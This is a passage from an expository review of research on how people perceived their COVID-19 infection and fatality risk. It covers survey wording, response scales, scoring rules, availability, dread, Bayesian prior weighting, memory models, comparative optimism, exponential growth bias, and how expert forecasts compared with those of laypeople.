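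The reworded question still asked about cases, but people seemed to answer it as if it asked about risk. Their answers were far above the official count, and those who gave higher answers took more precautions. Heffetz and Ishai changed several features at once, so their results don't show which change mattered most. They also didn't assign the old and new wordings at random, and they ran the second survey months later with a different sample. Still, a different sample seems unlikely to explain why answers rose from half the official count to 16 times that count.

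Memory is a plausible explanation. In 2020 news sites and official pages mostly reported absolute numbers of cases, so respondents asked for a number could start from one they had seen. Respondents asked for a percentage had no such figure to recall, and many people can't convert one format into the other. Heffetz and Ishai cite a survey in which only 57.7% of Americans could say how many of 1,000 lottery tickets would win if each had a 1% chance. They also cite a May 2020 survey that asked for infections per 1,000 people. The answers came to around 5% of the population, much closer to the stated chances than to the predicted cases, though that survey covered nine weeks. Asking for a count may therefore help only when people have heard a similar count before.

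### "Fifty-fifty" and zero

Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999) concluded that some people who write 50% in a survey mean "fifty-fifty" in the everyday sense of having no idea. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, they examined answers about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer, and found a suspicious spike at 50. It disappeared when respondents chose from a scale with explicit options instead of writing in any number.

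Answers of 50% that mean "I don't know" can badly distort an average. If 80 of 100 respondents put their infection risk at 5% and the other 20 write 50% because they don't know, the mean is 14%, while the median is still 5%. This may partly explain why the mean in the American panel of March 2020 was so much higher than the median.

Researchers can estimate how many answers of 50% are suspect. *Beliefs and Risk Perceptions About COVID-19* describes how they did this for two French surveys taken during lockdown.

 

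The French study fits a smooth curve to all the answers, then subtracts the share that the curve predicts between 45 and 55 from the share observed there. This shows how many excess answers there are but doesn't identify them. Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues (2002), in *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?*, also redistribute the excess across the rest of the scale, which requires an assumption about what those respondents would otherwise have said.

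Some people may write 50% to mean "I don't know", but this doesn't explain every high average. In Bundorf and colleagues' survey, the mean answer for grocery shopping was 40%. Even if 30% of respondents wrote 50% and all of them meant "I don't know", leaving them out would lower the mean only to about 36%.

Answers of 0% are ambiguous too, because some people who write zero feel invulnerable while others are rounding down from a small number. On a scale of whole percentages, someone who thinks her monthly risk is 0.4% has to write 0 or 1, and she will probably write 0 if she thinks in steps of five.

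Careless answers also tend to raise the average for a small risk, because nobody can answer below zero. If 95 people correctly say 1% and five pick a number at random between 0 and 100, the group's average rises to about 3.5%. A group can therefore appear to overestimate its risk in a survey when nearly everyone in it is right.

### Answer scales

*Measuring Subjective Probabilities* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2018) provides the most direct evidence on how the response scale affects the percentages people state. The study asked a representative Dutch sample for the probability of getting the flu, dying and other health events, and randomly assigned each person to one of three scales. One group wrote a number from 0 to 100, a second marked a point on a line, and a third used a line on which a magnifier appeared after a click. People using either line answered 0%, 50% or 100% less often than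 those who wrote a number, especially if they were weak with numbers.

Researchers have also tried adding detail at the bottom of the scale. In the swine flu study by Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, people first marked a line from 0 to 100%, and anyone who answered between 0 and 1% got a second question with more options in that range. Fewer people ended up at 0%, and the revised answers better predicted attitudes and self-reported behaviour, so some of the original zeros had been small positive estimates.

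A scale with more small numbers may also push answers down. *Comparing the Standard Rating Scale and the Magnifier Scale* (Gurmankin, Helweg-Larsen and colleagues, 2005) states that one such scale, the magnifier scale, was developed to reduce inflated estimates for rare health events. If such a scale lowers everyone's answers, overestimates will look smaller and underestimates will look larger.

This could explain part of the gap between the high American averages of spring 2020 and the low Dutch answers in *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions*, where respondents could choose from many small probabilities. They could also answer "do not know". About a fifth did, and some of them might have written 50% on an open scale.

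But the surveys also differed in country, in the period the question covered and in the stage of the epidemic, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the scale. The Japanese experiment of April 2023 is better evidence because it varied the answer options within one survey. Changing the options had a large effect, but it was much smaller than the 79-fold gap between chances and cases.

Researchers often judge a scale by how well the answers predict behaviour. Bruine de Bruin and Carman found that answers in all three of their formats predicted behaviour, slightly better with the lines. This doesn't show that the percentages are accurate. In the survey by Heffetz and Ishai, the answers that predicted precautions were the ones that contradicted respondents' own case predictions.

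### Paying people for accurate answers

Nobody in these surveys lost anything by giving a careless answer. Economists try to fix this with a scoring rule, a formula that sets a respondent's payment according to her stated probability and what then happens. A common version is the quadratic scoring rule. For a prize of up to $100,

payment = $100 × [1 − (x − r)²],

where r is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

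If a woman believes there is a 5% chance that her state will report a record number of cases next week, she can expect to earn $95.25 on average by answering 5%, but only $75 by answering 50%. Whatever she believes, the truthful answer has the highest expected payment, because stating a probability r when she believes p lowers her expected payment by $100 × (p − r)², with p and r written as decimals.

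The same formula works less well for small risks. If she says 1% when she believes 5%, her expected loss is only 16 cents, even though her answer is a fifth of what she believes. The rule gives people a good reason not to write 50% when they believe 5%, but almost no reason to work out whether the risk is 1% or 5%.

Harrison, Hofmeyr and colleagues (2022), in *Subjective beliefs and economic preferences during the COVID-19 pandemic*, used a quadratic rule with 598 students at Georgia State University. In each of six waves from May to October 2020, a different group of students bet on how many Americans would have died of COVID-19 by 1 December. Each student had 100 tokens to spread over ten ranges for the number of deaths. Tokens on the correct range raised the payment, but a student who put everything on one range earned the least possible if that range was wrong. Students could therefore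 show how unsure they were by spreading their tokens.

A cautious student may spread her tokens more widely than her beliefs justify, to avoid a very low payment. Harrison and colleagues measured attitudes to risk with a separate set of lottery choices and adjusted for them when estimating the students' beliefs. The official death toll on 1 December was 269,763. The students' mean estimate was 229,756 in May, about 15% too low, and 264,944 in late October, about 2% too low. The largest error was in September, when the mean was about 26% too high. Students also became more certain, though not steadily, as the standard deviation of their beliefs fell from about 75,000 deaths in May to about 10,000 in October.

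These errors are far smaller than those for infection risk, but payment may not be the reason. The experiment had no unpaid group, and the unpaid respondents in the survey by Heffetz and Ishai also did well on deaths, predicting 14% too few for the coming month. The answer ranges also gave students some help. Harrison and colleagues built them from epidemiological models, so that someone who agreed with the models would do best by betting about equally on every range. A student who had no idea and spread her tokens evenly would therefore have appeared well informed. Many students evidently didn't spread their tokens evenly, since *Eliciting beliefs about COVID-19 prevalence and mortality* (2021), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that students' beliefs differed markedly from the models.

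The students bet on national totals, but it is harder to pay people for accurate estimates of their own infection risk. *Eliciting health beliefs*, which applies the quadratic rule to beliefs about flu vaccination, notes that beliefs about one's own health raise special difficulties. To work out the payments for infection risk, researchers would have to test every respondent, including those without symptoms. Respondents could also change their behaviour after answering, and a payment that depends on infection might reward someone for catching the virus.

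Researchers can avoid this problem by paying people for accurate guesses about others. In *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making*, participants bet on experiences that other people had reported in an earlier survey. Payment may also discourage people from answering to make a political point, such as a Democrat deliberately understating the vaccination rate among Republicans. But this motive is unlikely to explain the gap that Heffetz and Ishai found, because the gap was about as large among Democrats (80-fold) as among Republicans (92-fold).

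The vaccine experiment used a newer formula, the binarized scoring rule, in which a more accurate answer raises the chance of winning a fixed prize. In theory, because the prize is fixed, even a cautious person has no reason to misstate her belief. But Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, in *Belief Elicitation*, found that people often misreported even a probability they had been told. When the researchers explained the incentives clearly, more than 40% of reports were wrong.

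### Noise or a feeling

This evidence could mean that stated percentages are mostly noise, because people have no probability in mind and pick a number based on the response scale. Alternatively, people could be using the percentages to express a feeling of danger, which also guides what they do.

The chances of infection that people stated predicted their behaviour, which pure noise would not do. Among Heffetz and Ishai's respondents, the tenth who gave the lowest chances stated 0.2% on average and took 4.0 of the nine precautions, while the tenth who gave the highest stated 66% and took 5.8. Adjusting for age, income, politics, state and date changed this relationship little. Respondents' perceptions of case numbers had almost no relation to the precautions they took. Heffetz and Ishai point to a similar pattern in another American survey from 2020, in which social distancing was much more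 strongly associated with people's stated chance of infection than with the number of cases they predicted.

People's answers were also fairly stable. Of the respondents, 2,618 took the survey twice, once before 2 June and once on or after that date. Individual differences, together with factors such as state and date, accounted for 81% of the variation in their stated chances. Random numbers would produce about 50%, because each person answered only twice, but 81% implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between a person's first and second answers, which is far too high to be noise.

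Percentages can be stable and linked to behaviour without expressing a feeling about the virus. Some people may tend both to give large numbers and to tick more boxes for precautions, or an anxious temperament may raise both answers. Heffetz and Ishai ruled out another explanation, that people invented a risk to match the precautions they had just reported, because the link was weaker when the question about precautions came first. Stated chances account for only about 4% of the variation in precautions, and these correlations don't show whether a higher estimate causes people to take more care.

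The Dutch survey more directly supports the role of feeling. People who worried more about infection rated it as more likely, even after the researchers allowed for respondents' experience of the virus. Worry may raise the estimate, or people may worry because they think infection is likely.

If percentages do express a feeling, words may express it better. Windschitl and Wells (1996), in *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, found that verbal answers predicted people's intentions better than numerical ones. They suggest that people reason more deliberately when they answer in numbers and more intuitively when they answer in words. Percentages may fall between words and case counts, because people asked for a number of cases tend to recall a figure from the news, while people asked for a percentage rely more on intuition.

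The idea that stated percentages express feelings fits the evidence better than noise alone, but it explains the differences between people's answers better than how high those answers are. Someone who says 60% probably feels more threatened than someone who says 5%, but there is little reason to think the person who says 60% would pay 60 cents for a ticket that wins a dollar if she is infected. Heffetz and Ishai suggest that people may not hold a single belief about infection. They may remember the reported number of cases quite well but act on a sense of danger that has little to do with it.

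## How do people arrive at an estimate for a disease they have never met?

In March 2020, people judging their risk of catching COVID-19 had a few weeks of news, memories of other illnesses and a sense of how threatening the disease felt. Psychologists and economists have several explanations of how people turn these into a probability. They developed most of these explanations for other risks, and the explanations differ on whether people should overestimate or underestimate their risk from a new disease.

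### Examples that come to mind

In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how frequent or probable something is by how easily examples come to mind. This usually works, because common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. People assume that more words begin with K than have K as their third letter, because words that begin with K are easier to think of, but in ordinary English text K is more often the third letter.

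Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, looked for the same error in beliefs about death. In one experiment, 74 people who had answered an advertisement in a student newspaper estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. As a guide, the researchers told one group that motor accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000. These are some of the answers from the first group:

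| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People in this group generally overestimated causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated the more common ones. Lichtenstein and colleagues also noticed that dramatic causes seemed to get higher estimates than quiet ones. People estimated more deaths from floods than from asthma, although asthma killed nine times as many. They underestimated deaths from homicide by a factor of about two, but deaths from diabetes by a factor of 18. Newspapers gave far more space to the dramatic causes, which suggested that people were relying on availability, or how easily examples came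 to mind. If so, a frightening new disease that fills the news should seem more likely than it is.

The finding about dramatic causes has not held up well, although it became a textbook example. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, tested it statistically, which the original researchers had not done, and added two later datasets from Germany and Switzerland. The news exaggerated dramatic causes in all three datasets, but people's estimates exaggerated them only in the original American data. Together, the datasets favoured no difference between dramatic and quiet causes by about seven to one. The number of cases of each cause that people could recall among their family, friends and acquaintances was a better predictor of their estimates.

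People therefore seem to rely on examples from their own lives and to discount many from the media. This changes the prediction for a new disease, because hardly anyone knows a patient early in an outbreak. A person who relies on her own circle will put the risk near zero at first and raise her estimate once friends fall ill.

In 2020, Americans who knew someone who had had COVID-19 tended to rate their own risk of infection higher than those who did not. *A study of COVID-19 vaccination in the US and Asia* reports surveys from June to November of that year, in which Americans who knew nobody with the virus put their chance of infection at 38% on average. The average was 42% among those with a friend or relative who had had a mild case and 50% among those who knew of a severe one. The difference was smaller for cases seen in the media, with an average of 47% among people who had seen a severe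 case and 44% among those who had seen none.

The same surveys show a larger gap by personal experience. Americans who had never been diagnosed gave an average estimate of 32%, and those who had recovered from a very severe case gave 56%. Recovery gives at least some protection for a while, so the higher estimate is hard to explain as a sober judgement about the next infection. However, people who have already caught the virus may have jobs or homes that expose them to it more. The difference by diagnosis was statistically significant in the United States and mainland China but not in Taiwan, Malaysia, Indonesia or India.

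People who use their friends' infections as evidence do not necessarily misjudge the risk. *A social network perspective on social cues for COVID risk perception* followed 88 first-year psychology students in 2021/22. On average, they estimated that 71.8% of their cohort had caught the virus in the past year, and 69.8% reported having caught it themselves. Students with more infections in their social circle gave higher estimates, both for the cohort and for their own chance of infection in the coming month. They were right to, because people catch the virus from those around them. Their friends' infections had no detectable effect on how severe they expected the illness to be.

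Availability, or judging a risk by how easily examples come to mind, misleads people when the examples are a poor sample of the danger ahead. A nurse's friends may all work in hospitals, or the wave that infected half of someone's relatives may already have passed. *Behavioral biases and heuristics in perceptions of COVID‐19 risks and prevention decisions* describes similar errors in other settings. Doctors who have recently seen a disease are more likely to diagnose it in the next patient, and people think floods are far more likely just after one has happened.

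### Dread and the neglect of probability

Fear may raise estimates even when few examples come to mind. In 1987 Paul Slovic summarised research in which people rated many hazards on qualities such as how new, deadly and controllable they were. Most of the ratings varied along two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dreaded hazards feel catastrophic, fatal and uncontrollable, while unfamiliar ones are new, invisible and poorly understood by science. The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they tended to judge it. In early 2020, COVID-19 was plainly high on both dimensions.

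But people can judge something risky without thinking it probable. In earlier work by Slovic's group, members of the public rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 activities, yet gave it the lowest estimate of deaths in an average year. Pachur draws the same distinction and accepts that news coverage may affect how risky something feels even if it doesn't distort judgements of frequency.

Dread therefore predicts a high perceived infection risk only if people's fear of the disease raises the percentage they estimate. The evidence for this is mixed. Dutch respondents who worried more gave higher estimates, but in Ecuador and Kenya people's answers about infection, hospitalisation and death were only weakly related. Those answers should have been more closely related if dread of dying had strongly influenced the answers about infection.

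The legal scholar Cass Sunstein coined the term probability neglect for cases in which emotion leads people to focus on how bad an outcome would be and largely ignore how likely it is. Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee demonstrated this in 2001 by asking people what they would pay to avoid a chance of a painful electric shock. The typical answer was $7 for a 1% chance and $10 for a 99% chance. For a possible $20 loss, the answers were $1 and $18.

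Probability neglect predicts that people will react almost as strongly to a small risk of infection with a new disease as to a large one. It is less useful for predicting the percentage they will state. Someone who has never thought about the size of the risk might write 50% because the disease terrifies her, or 0% because she has decided not to think about it.

Survey answers on precautions partly fit the idea. In the survey by Heffetz and Ishai, people who stated vastly higher chances of infection took only about two more precautions. That may be sensible, because washing one's hands takes so little effort that it is worth doing at almost any level of risk. A fair test would need to include more burdensome precautions and compare a dreaded disease with a mild one at the same infection risk.

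### Starting guesses and official figures

People can also overestimate a small risk without fear or faulty memory. Viscusi (1995), in *Government Action, Biases in Risk Perception, and Insurance Decisions*, uses a model he calls prospective reference theory. In this model a person doesn't take a stated risk at face value. She treats it as partial information and averages it with what she believed before:

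perceived risk = (γ × p + ξ × q) / (γ + ξ).

Here p is her starting guess, or prior, q is the risk she has been told, and γ and ξ are the weights she gives them. If her prior is 10%, the official figure is 0.5% and she weights them equally, her new estimate is (10% + 0.5%) / 2 = 5.25%, more than ten times the official figure.

This is ordinary Bayesian updating, and each step is reasonable given the one before. The weights work like sample sizes. Suppose her prior carries as much weight as observing 200 people, 20 of whom caught something similar in a month, and she treats the official figure as if it came from another 200 people, one of whom was infected. Together, that makes 21 infections among 400 people, or 5.25%.

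The same rule lowers large risks, because it pulls every figure towards the prior. With a prior of 10%, it gives these estimates:

| Weight of prior : weight of official figure | Official figure 0.5% | Official figure 5% | Official figure 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 5.25% | 7.5% | 20% |
| 1 : 9 | 1.45% | 5.5% | 28% |
| 1 : 99 | 0.6% | 5.05% | 29.8% |

The table also shows how sluggish the estimates can be. With equal weights, a tenfold rise in the official figure from 0.5% to 5% raises the estimate by less than half. (Viscusi makes an exception for stated risks of exactly 0% and 100%, which he assumes people accept as they are.)

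For a new disease, a person's estimate depends heavily on where her prior comes from. Viscusi suggests that in laboratory gambles, people start by treating all possible outcomes as equally likely. If someone did this with "infected" and "not infected", her prior would be 50%. Even if she then gave the official figure of 0.5% nine times as much weight as her prior, she would end up at 5.45%. A person who starts from her experience of colds might also have a high prior, while one who remembers that bird flu never reached her might start near zero and end up below the official figure.

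A count based on millions of people deserves far more weight than a hunch if it measures the right thing, but counts in the pandemic often left out undetected infections. Correcting for those with the CDC's two figures for the United States would raise 0.5% to about 2% or 4%. Some distrust of the official figure was therefore justified, though not quite enough to support an estimate of 5.25%.

Viscusi fitted the model to the data from Lichtenstein and colleagues and found that it accounted for people's overestimates of rare causes of death and underestimates of common ones. *Risk perception learning and willingness to pay to reduce heart disease risk* also offers some support from health, finding that people who received information about their risk revised their estimates broadly in line with Bayesian learning. But people know a good deal about heart disease, often from their own families,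 and have much less to start from when they judge a new virus.

Other processes can produce the same averages. In *Prospective reference theory* (König-Kersting and Ragin, 2026), an experiment on risky choices, participants' mistakes fitted Viscusi's model better than rival models. Those who responded least to differences in probability also tended to anchor, which means sticking too close to whatever number they have just seen. Lichtenstein's participants also anchored. The group told about 50,000 motor deaths gave higher estimates than the electrocution group for 34 of the 41 causes. An anchored estimate can look exactly like a weighted average, although the person has no good reason to give the first number that weight.

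Surveys on COVID-19 rarely recorded both a person's prior estimate and the figure they had heard, so we can't tell from them how much of the overestimation was reasonable. In the Japanese surveys, high estimates became less common while the risk rose. This fits the model only if people's prior estimates had also fallen or if they hadn't heard about the increase.

### Memory and imagination

In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) tried to explain how people estimate a risk when they have no relevant experience. They surveyed 4,525 Americans in May, July and November to December 2020. Respondents estimated how many of 1,000 infected people would die, so the survey measured beliefs about fatality risk rather than infection risk. The median answer was 3.3% and the mean 8.6%, while scientific estimates at the time were around 0.7%.

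Three things that have little to do with the virus predicted people's estimates. Those who had been in hospital for another reason in the past year gave a mean fatality estimate of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. People who overestimated how many Americans have red hair also gave higher fatality estimates. Respondents aged 18 to 30 put their own fatality risk at 8% on average, when it was really about 0.01%, while those over 69 put theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%.

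Bordalo and colleagues explain all three with a model of memory. When someone thinks about dying of COVID-19, she sometimes recalls a statistic and reports it. Otherwise she recalls an experience, her own or one she has heard about, and uses it to imagine the event. The more easily she can imagine it, the higher her estimate. The probability of recalling a particular experience e is

r(e) = S(e) / (sum of S over all her experiences),

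where S(e), between 0 and 1, is how similar the experience is to a COVID-19 death. If σ(e) is the chance that the experience lets her imagine such a death, her estimate from experience is the sum of r(e) × σ(e) over everything she might recall.

Suppose a young man has two relevant memories. One is a news report of a COVID-19 death, with a similarity of 0.8 and a 20% chance of making him imagine the event. The other is a spell of unemployment, with a similarity of 0.2 and no chance of doing so. His estimate is 0.8 × 20% / (0.8 + 0.2) = 16%. An older woman saw the same report and knows the same about the virus, but she has lived through five hardships like the unemployment. These memories draw some of her attention away from the report, so her estimate is lower, at 0.8 × 20% / (0.8 + 5 × 0.2) = 8.9%.

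If we add a memory of a hospital stay for a broken hip, with a similarity of 0.6 and a 15% chance of making her imagine a COVID-19 death, her estimate rises to 10.4%. She learned nothing about the virus from the stay, but remembering the beds, drips and worried relatives helps her imagine dying of it. A memory raises her estimate if it helps her imagine the event more than her average memory does, and lowers it if it helps less.

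Past hardship can raise or lower people's estimates. Among the 2,953 respondents with full data, those who had survived a life-threatening illness or injury gave somewhat higher estimates. Estimates were somewhat lower among those who had experienced poverty, dangerous work, military service, or the loss or serious illness of someone close to them. People who had already had COVID-19 gave clearly higher estimates, although surviving it might have reassured them.

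These effects of hardship are small, and the second depends on how one hardship is classified. Losing someone close to illness seems at least as similar to a COVID-19 death as a serious accident does, but Bordalo and colleagues count it among the dissimilar hardships. Without it, the effect is in the same direction but just misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06). They also designed the survey before they had the model, so the survey didn't test predictions made in advance. For a stricter test, they ran a preregistered experiment in 2023 with 3,000 people on the risk of a severe cyberattack. They asked some participants to recall an identity theft, money troubles or a bereavement before giving an estimate. As predicted, recalling an experience raised estimates more when people considered it similar to a cyberattack, and recalling it weakened the influence of their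 other memories.

The red hair result bears on the doubts about survey percentages, because it might only mean that some people tend to answer with large numbers. Bordalo and colleagues read it as a sign that these people rely more on experience and less on statistics. They found that respondents with high red hair estimates mostly reacted more strongly both to experiences that raise risk estimates and to hardships that lower them, which a tendency to give large numbers wouldn't explain.

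Their result on age is harder to generalize because other surveys found the opposite. In the American panel of March 2020 and in Japan, older people gave higher estimates of their fatality risk than younger people, though the difference was far smaller than the actual difference in risk. The surveys used different samples and question formats, and memory may well lower older people's estimates without always bringing them below those of younger people. That would explain why estimates rose so little with age in the American and Japanese surveys.

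Nobody in this study estimated an infection risk. If the model also applies to infection risk, it implies that people would give high estimates, since almost everyone has caught a cold or flu and can easily imagine catching another virus.

### Comparative optimism

People also judge their risk by comparing themselves with others, and they usually rate their own risk below that of similar people. This tendency is called comparative optimism. *Unrealistic Optimism and Risk for COVID-19 Disease* (Gassen, Nowak and colleagues, 2021) describes an early survey by the psychologist Neil Weinstein, in which 100 college students showed it for 34 of 45 threats to health or life. For a new disease, comparative optimism predicts that most people will think others are more likely to catch it than they are.

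Wise and colleagues found this in the United States in March 2020. Their respondents also expected anyone they infected to suffer more than they would themselves, by about 15 points on a 100-point scale. Most respondents were young, so many were probably right. Freer and Keefer (2022), in *Optimism Bias and Perceptions of Behavioral Factors for Preventing Severe COVID-19 Complications*, cite a British study that found strong optimism about events people felt they could control. They also cite a comparison of Italy and Romania in which optimism increased with age.

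People may feel in control partly because they overrate their own habits. Freer and Keefer asked 602 American adults in March 2021 which factors best prevent severe COVID-19. People who exercised frequently gave more credit to exercise, and those who took dietary supplements gave more credit to supplements. But drinkers and smokers didn't differ from other people in how important they thought it was to drink less or not smoke. The belief may also have come before the habit, since people who think exercise protects them have a reason to exercise.

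People can show comparative optimism without underestimating the risk. Wise and colleagues' respondents did so even though their estimates of their own risk were high.

The psychologists Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn raised a more basic objection in 2011, arguing that part of the apparent optimism is a statistical artefact that would appear even if everyone judged their risk perfectly. In a group of 100 people, for example, 80 might have a monthly infection risk of 1%, while the other 20, who work in hospitals, have a risk of 6%. The average risk is then 2%, so the 80 are right to say that their risk is below average.

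The answer scale can also make accurate answers look optimistic. Suppose the survey asks people to compare themselves with the average on a scale from −3 to +3, where each point stands for one percentage point of risk. The 80 correctly answer −1. The other 20 should answer +4, which would make the group's mean zero. But the scale stops at +3, so the mean is −0.2 and the group looks optimistic. Small samples add to this bias. If one person in 100 is highly exposed, a survey of 50 people will include no highly exposed people about 60% of the time, and almost all of its respondents will truthfully report a below-average risk.

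The same arithmetic makes an accurate group look pessimistic about rare good events. If a few people hold most of the tickets for a prize, most people have a below-average chance of winning. Genuine optimists should still rate their chances as above average, so questions about rare good events can help separate the two explanations.

The objection is strongest against surveys that use short comparison scales. It is weaker when people state two percentages, one for themselves and one for the average person, as in Wise and colleagues' survey. If the people in a representative sample judge risk accurately, the two means should be equal. That survey's sample was young and could have been at lower risk of infection than average, but younger adults turned out to catch the virus more often.

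Another test for unrealistic optimism is whether people in greater danger know that they are. Gassen and colleagues calculated clinical risk scores for 492 people in McLennan County, Texas. Those with high scores knew that they were more likely to become severely ill if infected, but thought they were less likely to be infected. This held after the researchers allowed for household size and exposure at work. The high scorers didn't generally behave more cautiously during the shelter-in-place order, and had travelled within Texas more recently, so staying at home is unlikely to explain their belief. They also reported less stress and depression, which fits the idea that optimism comforts people who are in danger.

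Even so, people with high scores tend to be older, and older Americans caught the virus less often. Some of Gassen's high-risk participants may have been right.

### Growth that doubles

An epidemic that is taking off grows exponentially, which means that it multiplies by the same factor in each period. People tend to picture it growing by the same amount instead. Suppose there are 1,000 cases and the number doubles every three days. Thirty days contain ten doublings, so the total reaches

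1,000 × 2¹⁰ = 1,024,000.

Someone who sees 1,000 new cases in the first three days and expects another 1,000 every three days will predict 11,000 cases, which is too low by a factor of 93.

Psychologists have studied this error since the 1970s, first with abstract series of numbers and then with examples such as duckweed spreading over a pond. Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, note that it persists when people are paid for accuracy and among people good at mathematics. People who make this error about a new disease are likely to be surprised by how fast the first wave spreads.

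Lammers and colleagues ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants guessed the total number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses rose almost in a straight line and understated the growth by 45.7%. The guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so participants had misjudged the growth, not just the number of cases. Conservatives understated the growth more than liberals did.

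In the second experiment, a random half of the participants first read three sentences explaining that many people wrongly assume steady growth and that the number of American patients was doubling every three days. Their guesses were closer to the real curve than the other half's, though still too low. These participants also supported social distancing more.

In the third, all participants read the current number of cases and learned that it was doubling every three days. They then predicted the number of cases 15 days later. One group gave only the final number, while the other first worked through four intermediate dates, three days apart. The second group's final predictions were 173% higher, and its members also supported distancing and a lockdown more. Since both groups had the same facts, the first group had trouble working out what the doubling time implied.

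German studies found the same error. In *What Makes Young People Think Positively About Social Distancing*, 39% of students strongly underestimated the number of cases in an example of exponential growth. Most of them still supported distancing, so people don't need to understand exponential growth to accept the measures. *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures* reports that short educational prompts reduced the error in Germany too and raised support for distancing.

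Doubling makes a poor long-range forecast, however. The United States had roughly 200,000 confirmed cases at the end of March 2020. If that number had kept doubling every three days, it would have reached about 200 billion by the end of May, many times the world's population. Growth slowed instead, and by May assuming linear growth gave much better forecasts than assuming continued doubling.

All these experiments measured how participants perceived case numbers and whether they supported policies. They don't show that participants changed their minds about their own infection risk. Heffetz and Ishai found a weak link between the number of cases people predicted and the chance they gave of being infected themselves, which suggests that many participants might not have changed their minds.

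### Too high or too low?

For a new disease that is still uncommon, the mechanisms predict the following errors in perceived infection risk:

| Mechanism | Predicted error |
|---|---|
| Availability | Too low while nobody one knows is ill; often too high after a severe case close by |
| Dread | Too high, if fear enters the percentage |
| Probability neglect | Either way; the answer hardly changes when the risk does |
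| Prospective reference theory | Too high if the real risk is below the prior, too low if it is above |
| Memory and simulation | Too high on average, less so for people with many unrelated memories |
| Comparative optimism | Too low compared with other people's risk, but not necessarily too low overall |
| Exponential growth bias | Too low while cases are multiplying |

The first, fourth and fifth explanations can explain why some people overestimate their risk while others in the same population underestimate it, because people differ in whom they know, what they assumed at the start and what they have lived through. Prospective reference theory makes the most testable prediction of the three. As an epidemic grows and the real risk rises above what people first assumed, overestimation should turn into underestimation, even if nobody becomes more complacent.

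The same person can also underestimate how far a disease will spread and overestimate her own risk of catching it. For example, a woman in a state of 10 million people might hear of 1,000 cases, doubling every three days. If she expects 11,000 cases in a month, she is predicting that about 0.1% of the state will have caught the virus, when ten doublings would bring the figure to about 10%. She may still put her own chance of infection at 40%, because she has recently been in hospital and can easily picture being ill.

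## How accurate was the information available to experts and officials?

People may have misjudged their infection risk in early 2020 because they missed good information or because there was none. It makes sense to blame the news or the government for these errors only if better information existed. A British survey from April 2020 helps show which errors were avoidable, because experts and laypeople answered the same questions.

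Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?*, surveyed 140 UK experts and 2,086 other UK adults, nearly all between 7 and 12 April. The experts were mostly statisticians, disease modellers, clinicians and epidemiologists, recruited through social media. Everyone made four estimates for the end of the year and, for each one, gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true answer.

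| Question | Outcome | Experts' median | Laypeople's median | Experts whose range contained the outcome | Laypeople whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths by 31 December | 75,346 | 30,000 | 20,000 | 36% | 10% |
| UK infections by 31 December | About 6.4 million | 4 million | 250,000 | 40% | 8% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, worldwide | 4.6 | 10 | 50 | 42% | 10% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infected, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 | 40 | 57% | 20% |

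The laypeople's median estimate of infections was too low by a factor of 25. If they had known and believed the experts' median, their estimate would have been too low by a factor of only 1.6. They also overestimated the UK fatality risk by a factor of more than three, while the experts were close. Better communication could have removed most of both errors. It would have helped much less with estimates of deaths, where adopting the experts' median would have reduced the error only from a factor of 3.8 to 2.5.

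Both groups were overconfident. On average, three of the four outcomes should have fallen inside each person's ranges, but only 1.8 did for the experts and 0.5 for the laypeople. Even among the quarter of laypeople who scored highest on a numeracy test, the average was only 0.7.

These figures are weaker evidence of overconfidence than they look, because all four questions concern one pandemic. In a reply to an online post, *A quick and crude comparison of epidemiological expert forecasts*, Daniel Filan gave the example of people predicting the roll of a 100-sided die. If they all give the same sensible range, they will all be right or all be wrong, so a single roll can't show whether they are overconfident. Similarly, if autumn 2020 had been milder, the number of deaths would have fallen inside more people's ranges, even if their reasoning had been no better.

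But the true fatality risk also fell outside the experts' ranges too often, and it depended much less on what happened that autumn. Recchia and colleagues also cite a review of forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, in which only 37% of predictions were within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Experts mostly overestimated how bad that outbreak would be, so their forecasts can be too high as well as too low.

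### Modellers and forecasting platforms

Epidemic modellers also forecast badly at first. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) reports 13 weekly surveys about the United States, each of 15 to 22 modellers, from February to May 2020. In the first four surveys, their combined forecast of confirmed cases at the end of the week was on average 51% too low. In the first five surveys, the typical modeller did worse than a naive rule that treated every number between the group's lowest and highest forecasts as equally likely.

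The combined forecast was more useful than most of the individual ones. McAndrew and Reich averaged the probabilities that the modellers gave to each outcome. If one modeller expects 10,000 to 20,000 cases and another expects 40,000 to 60,000, the average covers both ranges, so it shows more uncertainty than either forecast alone. The combined 90% range contained the actual number of cases every week. But Recchia and colleagues note that the narrower 80% range for 22 March ended at 24,180 cases, when the actual number was 33,404.

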